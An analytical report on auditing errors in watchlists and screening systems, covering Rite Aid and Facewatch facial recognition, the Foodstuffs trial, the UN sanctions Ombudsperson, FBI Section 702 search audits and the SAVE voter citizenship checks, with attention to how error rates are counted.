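The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 and shared its watchlist across stores. The public learned the extent of the program from the news agency Reuters in July 2020. Reporters had visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found the systems in 33 of them, according to Gizmodo Australia. Stores in poorer areas were nearly three times as likely to have the cameras. Rite Aid switched the system off after Reuters sent it the findings, according to beSpacific's *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores*.

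Rite Aid told Reuters that signs informed customers about the cameras. The reporters found no signs in more than a third of the stores with the cameras, according to Awesome Capital's repost of their article, *Rite Aid put facial recognition systems in hundreds of US stores* (2020).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Rite Aid in December 2023. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleges that Rite Aid did not tell customers it was using facial recognition and told employees not to reveal the system to customers or the media. Rite Aid settled, and no court has tested the allegations. Alder reports in The HIPAA Journal that the company said it fundamentally disagreed with them and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores.

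Some customers had complained to Rite Aid after employees confronted them. One complaint came from the mother of an 11-year-old girl whom staff had stopped and searched because of a false match. Several customers blamed racial profiling.

### What Rite Aid did not record

According to the complaint, Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible," and they enrolled at least tens of thousands of people. The images came from security cameras, employees' phones and sometimes news reports. Many were blurry or badly lit, which broke the company's own rules, and Rite Aid generally kept them indefinitely.

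An alert showed an employee the two images and an instruction, but usually not the similarity score. The most common instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Staff were supposed to call out the person's name first, but by July 2020 most entries had no name.

Rite Aid never asked either of its two suppliers for evidence of accuracy, and it did not measure false positives during its pilot. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the system listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance." The first system had no way to record whether an alert was right. Its replacement let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match," but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts.

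The true error rate could therefore lie anywhere in a wide range, as with the insurance refusals that nobody appealed. The recorded outcomes can also be wrong, because an employee who sends the wrong person away may never find out.

The FTC still found many probable errors by checking when and where each alert occurred. In those eight months, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. More than 2,000 came so close in time to an alert for the same person at a distant store that nobody could plausibly have visited both. One image set off over 900 alerts at more than 130 stores in five days.

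Another image, uploaded by staff in the Bronx in May 2020, had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July. Over 99 percent were in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3 percent of the alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match.

Like the California auditors' search for gang members with impossible birth dates, this method did not require identifying the customers. Rite Aid could have programmed the system to suspend any image that set off alerts on both coasts within a day, which would have caught the image from the Bronx. But the method misses false matches between a thief and a customer from the same neighborhood, because the customer's visits look just like the thief's.

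The evidence on race is less direct. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low similarity scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. In its press release, the FTC goes further and says the system was more likely to produce false positives in those areas. This inference is reasonable, but Rite Aid had not recorded the outcomes needed to measure the difference.

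### What the FTC order requires

The FTC treated Rite Aid's failure to track false positives as part of an unfair business practice, so a company can break US consumer protection law by not looking for its system's errors. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. It did not include a fine (Mayer Brown, *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use*, 2023).

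If Rite Aid uses another biometric surveillance system, meaning one that identifies people by their bodies or behavior, it must monitor the risks and stop using the system if it cannot control them. It must also post clear signs, notify people when it enrolls them and when it acts against them, and answer complaints in writing. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology*, the notice of enrollment must also be in writing. That would be difficult with a list like the old one, which included people whose names the company did not know.

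### The Foodstuffs trial

Foodstuffs tested facial recognition openly in 25 supermarkets from February 8 to September 7, 2024. It hired an analytics firm, Scarlatti, to evaluate the trial, and New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner ran an inquiry alongside it. The Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* reports 225,972,004 face scans, including repeat scans of the same person, and 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 as matches.

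Scarlatti found nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person, and in two of them they asked the person to leave. About half of all alerts led to an approach, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. These figures support several very different error rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed alerts per face scanned | 534 ÷ 225,972,004 | 1 in 423,000 |
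| Unconfirmed alerts as a share of all alerts | 534 ÷ 1,742 | 31% |
| Known wrong approaches as a share of all alerts | 9 ÷ 1,742 | 0.5% |
| Known wrong approaches as a share of all approaches | 9 ÷ about 870 | 1% |

Foodstuffs said it had been right more than 98 percent of the time across the 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed only 69 percent of those alerts, though the 98 percent figure is plausible for the cases in which they approached someone. Some of the other 31 percent may have been correct matches that staff were unable to check.

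The number of known mistakes grew as more people examined the records. When the trial ended, Foodstuffs North Island reported one misidentification and four cases in which staff established a customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* argued that all five were misidentifications, and Scarlatti later counted nine.

The Commissioner's full report mentions up to 13 cases in which staff skipped the required double check or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, Sagen points to another 104 cases in the report with incomplete notes. In 31 of them, staff had approached someone without recording whether the person matched. Sagen counts all 117 cases as potential failures, though a missing note does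 not show that the customer was the wrong person. If staff approached the wrong person in all 117 cases, the error rate among approaches would be about 13 percent instead of 1 percent.

### Errors the evaluation could have missed

A "confirmed" match means employees thought two faces looked the same. If they were wrong and the customer left without arguing, the records would show a success. The evaluation also could not reliably count customers whom staff followed but never spoke to.

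Staff may have put some people on the watchlist who had done nothing wrong. The software would then match their faces correctly, and the two-person check would confirm the match. Finding these errors requires reviewing footage of the original incidents, ideally for a random sample of watchlist entries.

The totals also don't show how many people on the list walked in without setting off an alert. A red team could measure this by adding volunteers to the list and sending them past the cameras, along with people who resemble them.

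The trial did not record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) found the trial lawful but could not rule out bias, including against Māori and Pacific people, because the software's developers lacked training data for New Zealand's population. Foodstuffs could compare error rates across groups of volunteers. Matched-pair tests would not work, because no two faces differ only in ethnicity.

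Privacy rules also limit what an auditor can check later. Under Foodstuffs' current procedure, the system deletes non-matching faces within 60 seconds and deletes the live image behind an alert at midnight. The company keeps a record of the alert for three years, without the image. An independent reviewer could check a random sample of alerts each day before the system deletes the images. This would be better than keeping every image, because deletion protects customers.

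Foodstuffs raised its match threshold from 90 to 92.5 percent after two harmful misidentifications, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, and later raised it to 93 percent. Each store searches only for people on its own watchlist, and staff review the entries every quarter, partly to remove images that cause too many false positives.

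### Facewatch in the United Kingdom

British chains including Sainsbury's, B&M, Home Bargains and Sports Direct use a facial recognition system from the company Facewatch. Carroll (2026), in *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech*, reports that the system sent more than 50,000 alerts in April 2026 and that Facewatch claims it is 99.98 percent accurate. If this means that 99.98 percent of alerts are correct, about ten of that month's alerts were wrong. If it means that one innocent customer in 5,000 triggers an alert, the system would send 200 wrong alerts for every million innocent customers scanned.

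Neither reading covers mistakes by employees. At a Sainsbury's in London, staff told Warren Rajah to leave after an alert about someone else. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) reports that he had to send Facewatch his passport and a photo to prove he was not on any list. In April 2025, a B&M store in Cardiff barred Byron Long, saying he had stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. Security footage showed that he had paid for a packet of cat treats. Facewatch attributed both cases to human error. The software may well have identified Long correctly, but the theft accusation linked to his image was false.

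Some false accusations may be deliberate. A former security guard said that shops had put innocent people on watchlists for malicious reasons, according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026).

These customers learned that something was wrong when an employee confronted them, and then had to find out why. Big Brother Watch's *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (2026) reports that a woman whom Sports Direct wrongly accused of stealing shoes had to provide more personal data before she could learn what the accusation was. Big Brother Watch said in May 2026 that it had been in contact with 21 wrongly flagged people over the past year. These cases show that errors happen, but they are little help in estimating how often, because Facewatch would send about 600,000 alerts a year at April's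 pace.

The cause of a failure can remain in dispute even when the case is well publicized. In August 2026 a Sainsbury's store in London suspended its facial recognition system after staff wrongly ejected a customer, Matt Arnold. OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the error to the software. The store said an employee had mishandled a correct alert, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Британский магазин приостановил ИИ-распознавание лиц после обвинения покупателя в краже* (2026). An outsider would need the alert and the store's footage to tell which account is right.

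Wrong alerts may soon have more serious consequences. In July 2026 Facewatch announced plans to alert police about four seconds after a flagged person enters a store (Stan, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, 2026). That leaves little time for two employees to compare the faces first. That month Sainsbury's was expanding its use of Facewatch to 150 stores (OECD, *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Shopper During Crime Prevention Rollout*, 2026).

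### Why retailers use the systems

Retailers want to recognize people who have already stolen from them or attacked their staff. Foodstuffs says repeat offenders committed 58 percent of the crime recorded between 2023 and 2025 in the stores with facial recognition. Without facial recognition, guards have to recognize these people from memory, and the guard who dealt with someone last time may be off duty or have left the job. Foodstuffs also says police do not attend thefts of less than NZ$1,000.

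Scarlatti estimated that the trial reduced serious harm, such as assaults and abuse, by 16 percent, or about 100 incidents. By July 2026, it estimated that 369 incidents had been avoided since the trial began, a reduction of 13 percent. Sagen notes that the comparison stores reported less data as the trial went on, so the evaluation had to rely more on changes over time. Those changes can have causes other than facial recognition, which makes the estimates less certain.

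Guards working from memory also accuse the wrong people, and they leave no log of near misses to audit. But Scarlatti judged that facial recognition probably led to more wrongful approaches overall, because staff approached more people. It still concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### Whether a sign at the door is notice

Foodstuffs puts large signs in English and Māori at every entrance, before customers come within range of the cameras. The signs explain the system's purpose and where to find out more. But only 67 percent of surveyed customers knew their store was using facial recognition, according to figures Sagen quotes from the inquiry.

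Customers can learn from a sign that the system exists, but not whether staff have enrolled them or received an alert about them, so the sign is not notice of a decision. If staff confront them, the sign at least lets them guess that a camera was involved and ask for the record.

Foodstuffs lets people ask whether they are on a store's list once it has verified their identity. To request removal, they should give the date and time of the incident and describe what happened. Someone whom staff enrolled by mistake may not know any of these details and would have to ask for their record first.

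Secrecy is harder to justify for a shop watchlist than for a terrorist watchlist. Scarlatti attributed about half of the reduction in harm to deterrence, which works only if offenders know that the store will recognize them. Staff could give everyone they approach after an alert a slip with the alert's reference number, the reason for the listing and a contact for complaints. Customers whom staff only watched would still not know about the alert, so the store would have to check its own records for errors in those cases.

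## Officials who may see the secret evidence

A government that suspects someone of terrorism may have good reason to keep its evidence secret. Some governments therefore let an official examine it on behalf of the people affected, who cannot see it. The UN Ombudsperson does this for people on a sanctions list, and Justice Department lawyers do it for Americans whose messages the FBI searches. Several US oversight offices were set up to do it for people affected by surveillance and border security. AI makes none of the decisions described here. Diplomats choose the names on the sanctions list, and FBI employees choose what to search for.

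### The Kadi case and the UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and organizations linked to Al-Qaida and ISIL (Islamic State). Every country must freeze their money and stop listed people from crossing its borders. In October 2001 a committee of the Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. Officials did not show him the evidence, and he could not challenge the UN's decision in any court.

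In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's asset freeze as it applied to Kadi, because he had been given no chance to answer the accusations against him. European governments were then obliged to enforce UN sanctions that their own courts might strike down. In December 2009 the Security Council created the Ombudsperson to independently review requests for removal from the sanctions list. The UN removed Kadi in October 2012 after the Ombudsperson reviewed his case.

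After receiving a petition, the Ombudsperson asks the governments involved for information, which takes at least four months. The Ombudsperson then questions the petitioner, usually in person, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. For example, Lionel Dumont's petition reached the committee in December 2023, and the committee removed him from its list in February 2025, almost 14 months later (Malanjum 2025, *Письмо Омбудсмена от 28 марта 2025 года на имя Председателя Совета Безопасности*).

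A recommendation to remove someone takes effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless all 15 members agree to keep the person on the list or one of them asks the Security Council to decide. Before the Council adopted this rule in 2011, every member had to agree to a removal, so a single country could block it. According to the United Nations, the committee had not overturned any of the Ombudsperson's recommendations by 2024.

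By March 28, 2025, the office had accepted 112 petitions. The committee had decided 105 of them after a full review, granting 72 and refusing 33. It removed 67 people and 28 organizations as a result. As with removals from the US watchlist, a successful petition does not prove that the original listing was a mistake, because the Ombudsperson considers only whether the listing has a reasonable and credible basis today.

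The list is public, so people can find out that they are on it, but few apply for a review. The office received no new petitions between late March and late September 2024 and accepted only one in the six months after that. *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) suggests that many listed people do not know they can ask for a review.

### Evidence that governments will not share

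Richard Malanjum, a Malaysian judge who was Ombudsperson when he wrote these reports, could not order a government to hand over anything. His office had 22 standing arrangements for access to classified information, plus one for a single case. In two cases that ended in mid-2024, seven governments never answered his requests. Others told him only whether they wanted the person to stay on the list.

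A government's silence can help the petitioner. Malanjum thinks that once someone has given reasons for removal, the governments defending the listing must answer with more than the published summary of the accusations. If they do not, he may find too little evidence to justify the listing. Michigan's unemployment agency did the reverse when it treated claimants' failure to answer a questionnaire as proof of fraud. The drawback of Malanjum's approach is that a government may keep strong evidence secret, and a dangerous person may be removed from the list as a result. A government may also hold information that would clear the petitioner, and the Ombudsperson would have no way of knowing.

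Some governments share security information only in person, so the travel budget matters. In one case the UN did not provide the money in time, and Malanjum had to cancel meetings with officials and interviews with the petitioner and a character witness. The committee gave him two more months, and he eventually made the trip. Slow translation also delayed decisions, because the committee needs each report in six languages.

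The Ombudsperson's own position was insecure too. Malanjum was reappointed until February 2027 (United Nations, *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, 2024), but his consultant's contract depended on the budget, and in March 2025 he reported that it had become less secure. That month he also gave notice that he would resign on October 1. He wanted to give the UN time to find a successor because he worried that nobody would protect his staff's independence if the post fell vacant.

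### Audits of the FBI's searches

Americans whose names the FBI looks up in intercepted messages rarely find out. Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 to let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and this collection includes messages those foreigners exchange with Americans. FBI employees can search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or e-mail address if they have good reason to expect useful intelligence.

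Justice Department lawyers have checked samples of these searches, looking at what the employee searched for and why. This is simpler than checking a benefit refusal or a watchlist entry, because the lawyers need to know only whether the employee had a proper reason to search. They can find a violation without contacting the American or establishing whether that person did anything wrong, but they have to rely on the reason the employee gives.

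Reviews by the government and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board uncovered serious abuses. Laperruque (2025), in *Statement for the Record* for the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists improper searches for peaceful protesters, journalists, members of Congress, a batch of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and a state judge who had reported civil rights violations to the FBI.

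The FBI tightened its rules for searching Section 702 messages in 2021 and early 2022. Its computer system had included these messages in searches by default, and employees now had to choose to include them. They also needed a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches and had to write down a reason before reading the results of a search for an American. Congress put most of these changes into law in April 2024.

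The number of searches then fell sharply. The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from The Record, and those for the last two years from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), published by the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

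The first drop exaggerates the effect of the new rules, because about 1.9 million of the 2021 search terms concerned possible victims of foreign cyberattacks. The later declines are still large. ODNI attributes the low recent numbers mainly to tighter controls and employees' caution in applying the 2024 law.

Nearly all of the rise of about a third in 2025 came from searches that found no Section 702 information. The Record reports that roughly 38 percent of searches found some in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025, which works out to about 2,100 searches in each year. A search that finds nothing can still break the rules, but it does not expose anyone's messages.

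### What a compliance rate shows

Laperruque cites three error rates from after the FBI began changing its rules. An internal FBI audit put the share of improper searches at 4 percent for 2021 to 2022. In opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the rules for Section 702 each year, the rate was 1.7 percent for 2022 and 4.2 percent for January 2022 to October 2023. The periods overlap, so these figures do not show whether compliance was getting better or worse.

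An agency can present an improper-search rate of 1.7 percent as more than 98 percent compliance. Laperruque instead multiplies the rates by the number of searches. The FBI made 204,090 searches for Americans in 2022, counting repeated searches, so between about 3,500 and 8,600 of them were improper. The number of improper searches matters more to the public than the rate, and it can fall even if the rate does not. At an unchanged rate of 4 percent, the 7,413 searches in 2025 would include about 300 improper ones.

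Neither number measures how serious the violations were. Forgetting to record the reason for a legitimate search may count the same as looking up a senator for no good reason. The error rate also depends on how auditors count batches. Counting the search for 19,000 donors as one mistake would barely affect the rate for a year like 2022, but if auditors counted every donor, that batch alone would equal about 9 percent of the year's searches.

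A random sample would also probably miss the rarest abuses, such as a handful of improper searches for politicians among 200,000. Auditors could find these more easily by comparing every search term with a list of politicians, judges and journalists, much as the California auditors searched the whole gang database for impossible birth dates. According to Laperruque, improper searches for a US senator, a state senator and a judge took place after the FBI adopted its new rules.

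The 2024 law went further and required the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI identifies as being for an American. This is practical because there are only a few thousand such searches a year, and it avoids the uncertainty of sampling. But the audit misses any search in which an employee wrongly records an American as a foreigner. To find these errors, auditors would need to separately sample the searches recorded as being for foreigners and look for Americans among them.

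Auditors who check only the searches that employees made also cannot find the ones they should have made. In April 2026, the Oversight Board's staff warned that the drop in searches might reflect hesitation and cause the FBI to miss threats, Nextgov reports. The drop alone does not show whether employees had become too cautious or had stopped making unnecessary searches. Auditors could find out by reviewing a random sample of FBI investigations and asking whether a search would have been justified in each. The 2009 audit of watchlist nominations found missing names this way.

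The American also may not learn about a violation even when officials find it. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, says that possible intentional misconduct goes to the FBI's Inspection Division and that the FBI reports compliance problems to Congress. The government must notify defendants when it plans to use certain evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance against them, but it did so in only six criminal proceedings in 2025, counting all parts of the surveillance law.

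Agron Hasbajrami, a defendant who did receive notice, won a ruling in January 2025 that the warrantless searches of his messages had violated the Constitution. The government had told him about the Section 702 surveillance only after he pleaded guilty.

Laperruque wants a court to approve searches for Americans' messages in advance, because an audit comes only after an official has read them. His proposal makes exceptions for people who consent, such as the targets of a kidnapping plot, and for some searches related to cyberattacks. Opponents argue that waiting for a judge could delay an urgent search. The Oversight Board's staff report credits information from Section 702, including from approved searches for Americans, with helping to free several US hostages abroad. Both sides can accept the audit figures, because they disagree about whether avoiding delays justifies a few hundred or a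 few thousand improper searches.

### The Oversight Board without a quorum

Members and staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified records and choose which programs to examine. The Board can only advise, but Congress has sometimes followed its advice. The Board's review of the mass collection of Americans' phone records contradicted claims that the program had stopped many terrorist attacks, and Laperruque notes that some of its recommendations became law in 2015.

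The Board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum. In January 2025, the same month the Board published its findings on the terrorist watchlist, President Donald Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican. Two of the three sued. A federal judge ruled in May that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July.

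The dispute concerned a gap in the law on removing the Board's members. In 2007 Congress deleted a provision that members "serve at the pleasure of the President," which Laperruque takes as evidence that it wanted to protect them from dismissal. But Congress did not limit the reasons for which a president may remove them. The government argued that without such a limit, the president keeps the power to remove them. It also argued more broadly that officials who exercise executive power should answer to an elected president, who is responsible for national security.

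The Board's staff can continue some work without a quorum. They issued their April 2026 report on Section 702 under a policy that the full Board adopted in October 2024, before the removals. The report concluded that the surveillance was valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. Critics quoted by Nextgov dismissed it as the view of a single member appointed by Trump.

The report's conclusions may be right, and the people who wrote it had seen evidence that the critics had not. But most readers cannot check the conclusions against the classified records, so they have to trust the people who did. Laperruque had predicted this problem a year earlier. If a Board whose members can be fired for criticism finds that the government is using its powers properly, people will wonder what it left out. Members from both parties would be more likely to object publicly if a report omitted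 important evidence, though they cannot guarantee a correct finding.

### The offices at Homeland Security

Congress also created oversight offices inside the Department of Homeland Security, which runs border control, immigration enforcement and airport screening. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated complaints about any part of the department and reviewed its policies. The immigration detention ombudsman could inspect detention centers without warning, and a separate ombudsman helped people with problems in their visa and citizenship applications.

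In March 2025 the department moved to eliminate almost all the jobs in the three offices. It argued that the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles, and that cutting them would free resources for the department's main work. Oversight takes staff time, and an agency can reasonably object to three offices examining similar complaints. But an office would have trouble stopping an unlawful practice without ever slowing the department's work.

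Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights and two other organizations sued in April 2025, arguing that the department could not abolish offices that Congress required. The department then told the court that it was keeping all three offices and would carry out their legal duties with new staff. The offices continued with far fewer employees. Requiring an office by law therefore gives it limited protection, because a department can keep the office open but leave it too small to investigate much.

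Even before the cuts, some oversight offices offered little help to people with watchlist problems. GAO found that the ombudsmen and information centers at the TSA and the border agency refer these people to DHS TRIP, the ordinary redress program for travelers. A traveler who contacts an ombudsman after receiving an uninformative letter from DHS TRIP may therefore be referred back to the same program.

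Inspectors general can investigate, but officials told GAO that contacting these other offices generally does not change or reveal a person's watchlist status. A lawsuit can have more effect, because when someone who has filed a watchlist-related complaint also sues, the screening center's redress office asks the relevant agencies to review the listing and gives them ten days to send any new information. The agencies could apply the same deadline when an ombudsman asks about a listing, without telling the traveler anything secret.

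### Combining access with the power to act

Each of these reviewers lacks something that another one has:

| Reviewer | Access to evidence | Can start an inquiry without a complaint? | Force of the findings | Security of the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Ombudsperson | Whatever governments agree to share | No | Removal follows unless the committee or the Security Council intervenes | Fixed term, but on a consultant's contract |
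| Justice Department auditors | FBI search records | Yes | The surveillance court can demand changes | They work for the department that oversees the FBI |
| Oversight Board | Classified records | Yes | Advice only | The president removed three members in 2025 |
| Homeland Security civil rights office | The department's records | Yes | Advice only | The law requires the office, but the department controls its staffing |

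The UN Ombudsperson has the most influence over individual cases but can review only those of people who apply. If an innocent person on the list never hears of the procedure, the Ombudsperson cannot take up the case. Like the Dutch National Ombudsman, the Oversight Board can look into cases that nobody has complained about, but it cannot make an agency correct them.

A Board with a quorum could use its access to audit a random sample of the Americans on the terrorist watchlist and publish the error rate without naming anyone or describing the evidence.

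The Board would still need a way to get wrong listings corrected. Congress could borrow the UN's rule and have a recommended removal take effect after 60 days unless a senior official rejects it in writing. That official could still keep a dangerous person on the list, but would have to read the Board's reasons and take responsibility for the decision. The Board could then report how many of its recommendations officials had rejected, without revealing who was listed.

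## Checking voters' citizenship with the SAVE database

Voters whom the federal SAVE database flags as possible noncitizens usually get a letter asking them to prove their citizenship, whereas Americans whose messages the FBI searches rarely find out and so can't respond. Texas told its counties to cancel the registration of anyone who did not reply in time. A citizen who never opened the letter then looks the same in the records as a noncitizen who had no proof to send.

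U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) database.

### From benefit checks to whole voter rolls

SAVE dates from 1987 and originally helped agencies check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Friedman and Orey (2026), in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*, explain why election offices seldom used it before 2025. Each search carried a fee, covered one person and required an immigration number that election offices rarely have. SAVE also held no information on citizens born in the United States.

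In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give states free access to federal citizenship data. The department dropped the fee, connected SAVE to Social Security records, and let states upload thousands of voters at a time. A state can now search with a Social Security number or just its last four digits. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune quote a USCIS official who said his staff tested the new version and put it into use in two weeks.

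States made about 60 million voter queries to SAVE between January 2025 and April 2026, according to a government filing cited by Hutzler (2026) in *The Supreme Court is letting Trump use a faulty database for purges*. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026) reports that SAVE flagged about 10,000 potential noncitizens among some 49 million registrations, or one in 4,900.

SAVE matches data and does not use machine learning. It first looks up the voter's citizenship in Social Security records. If those records don't show that the voter is a citizen, the department searches its other databases. If it finds no proof of citizenship there either, it flags the voter to the state.

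The method works badly for naturalized citizens, meaning immigrants who later became citizens. Many received a Social Security number years before they naturalized, and their Social Security record may still show their old status. The Department of Homeland Security has more accurate records of who became a citizen, but it needs a person's immigration number to search them and cannot always find that number. It can therefore flag someone as a noncitizen even though it granted that person citizenship.

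The Washington Times (2026) reports two other common causes of error. Some people born abroad were citizens from birth but never obtained an official record of their citizenship. Others became citizens automatically as children, through a parent, and never updated their files.

USCIS told Congress that SAVE was 98 percent accurate in 2025. The Washington Times explains that this figure measures how often USCIS staff reached the right answer when they checked a record by hand, not how many of SAVE's flags were right.

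### What happens to a flagged voter in Texas

Consider an invented voter, Elena, who moved to Texas as a permanent resident and got a Social Security number. She later became a citizen, showed her passport when she renewed her driver's license, and registered to vote at the same office. This is how the process could have gone for her:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Texas runs its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE, which finds her old Social Security record and flags her |
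| October 2025 | The state sends counties the names of 2,724 flagged voters, including hers |
| Late October | Her county mails a letter asking for proof of citizenship within 30 days. She has moved and never sees it |
| Late November | The county cancels her registration |
| March 3, 2026 | Texas holds its primary elections. She can vote only if she first proves her citizenship, at an elections office or the polling place |
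| May 4 to June 16 | The Department of Public Safety, which issues licenses, checks the flagged voters against its files and finds her passport |
| July 29 | The state tells counties to reinstate people like her, who need not do anything |

The rules and the dates of the state's actions come from the investigation and The Fulcrum's *Texas Confirms Some Flagged As Potential Noncitizens on Voter Rolls Had Provided DPS Proof*. Much the same happened to some real voters. Anthony Nel, a citizen for over a decade, lost his registration 30 days after SAVE flagged him, according to the ACLU of D.C.

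Until someone opened the license files, Elena's county would have known only that SAVE had flagged her and that she had not replied. Michigan's unemployment agency treated silence as proof of fraud in the same way. The effect on the apparent error rate is easy to see in Denton County, north of Dallas, where SAVE flagged 84 voters:

| Outcome | Voters |
|---|---|
| Proved that they were citizens | 12 |
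| Had stated on their registration form that they were not citizens | 14 |
| No clear answer | 58 |

If the county counted a failure to respond as confirmation, SAVE would have been right about 72 of the 84, or 86 percent. If everyone in the last row was a citizen, it was right about only 14, or 17 percent. The county's records are consistent with any rate from 17 to 86 percent.

Of the 26 voters whose status the county could establish, 46 percent were citizens, but that share may not apply to the other 58. Citizens have more reason to reply than noncitizens and can usually find the papers. Noncitizens may stay silent, especially since USCIS also refers flagged voters for possible criminal investigation. The county's elections administrator, Frank Phillips, followed the state's instructions and removed everyone who missed the deadline. His "gut feeling" was that most of the flagged voters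 were citizens.

In November 2025, Missouri told counties to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote while the state checked SAVE's results. The state planned to write only to people still on its list of flagged voters at the end of its review, so a citizen whom a county blocked in November and restored in January might never have heard about it. Zuzana Kocsisova, a naturalized citizen in St. Louis, learned from a reporter that SAVE had flagged her. By then the state had dropped her from its list.

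Officials can also describe flagged voters as if they were confirmed noncitizens. In December 2025, Harmeet Dhillon, a senior Justice Department official, said that checks of 47.5 million voter records had found "several thousand noncitizens." NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that the department declined to say whether these were confirmed or only potential noncitizens.

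### Checking flags against records already on file

County officials found many of the errors without hearing from the voters. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, Missouri, received a list of 74 flagged voters and pulled their registration forms. The second form had the initials of one of her staff, who had helped the man register at his naturalization ceremony. More than half of the 74 were citizens. Other Missouri clerks recognized neighbors and colleagues on their lists.

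In Texas, the most useful records were at the Department of Public Safety, which keeps copies of the passports and other documents that people show to get a license. The license alone doesn't prove citizenship, because permanent residents can get one too. Officials used the department's files to clear three of the nine flagged voters in Potter County and 11 of 97 in Travis County, which includes most of Austin.

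The state had not made this check before sending out the lists. According to Votebeat's *Texas is cross-referencing its list of potential noncitizen voters with driver’s license records* (2026), the state elections director, Christina Adkins, gave counties two reasons. She had expected the department's records to agree with SAVE because the department already used it. Department staff also had to look up each person by hand, and federal law bars systematic removals of voters in the 90 days before a federal election, so such removals had to be finished by early December.

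The second reason is somewhat persuasive. The check took about six weeks, so if it had started when the state announced the flags on October 20, it would have ended just as the window closed. But the state could have waited until after the primary to remove anyone, which would have left at most 2,724 possible noncitizens on a roll of 18 million for a few more months.

Texas published the results of its review on September 15, 2026. The state found that 578 of the 2,724 flagged voters, or 21 percent, were citizens, as quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). Officials referred another 117 people to the state attorney general, which leaves about 2,000 in neither group.

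Passport data that USCIS added to SAVE after the state's first search provided the proof for 506 of the 578 corrections. Replies to letters and license files therefore accounted for at most the other 72. The remaining 2,000 could still include citizens who have never had a passport.

### What "one in five" means

In December 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, published a study of SAVE by Friedman and Orey's team. It covered four jurisdictions that had detailed data on what happened to flagged voters. The main result was that 22 percent of the people flagged were US citizens (News From The States, *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5 are citizens*, 2026).

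Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable, but valuable initial screen*, writes that SAVE misidentified "at least one in five American voters." A reader could take this to mean a fifth of all voters, which in Texas would be 3.6 million people. The Texas figures show how different the two shares are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
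| Voters flagged | 2,724 ÷ 18 million | 1 in 6,600 |
| Flags known to be wrong | 578 ÷ 2,724 | 21% |
| Voters known to be wrongly flagged | 578 ÷ 18 million | 1 in 31,000 |

However, most of the 578 appear to be naturalized citizens, who make up only a small part of the roll, so their chance of a wrong flag is much higher than one in 31,000.

The 22 percent is a lower bound for the four jurisdictions because it counts only people who were shown to be citizens. A citizen who ignored the letter and whose records nobody checked counts as a flagged voter but not as an error. The known error rate in Texas rose as officials checked more thoroughly. Early in 2026, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from 97 counties and found that just over 5 percent of flagged voters had turned out to be citizens. By September, the state's review of the whole list had put the figure at 21 percent.

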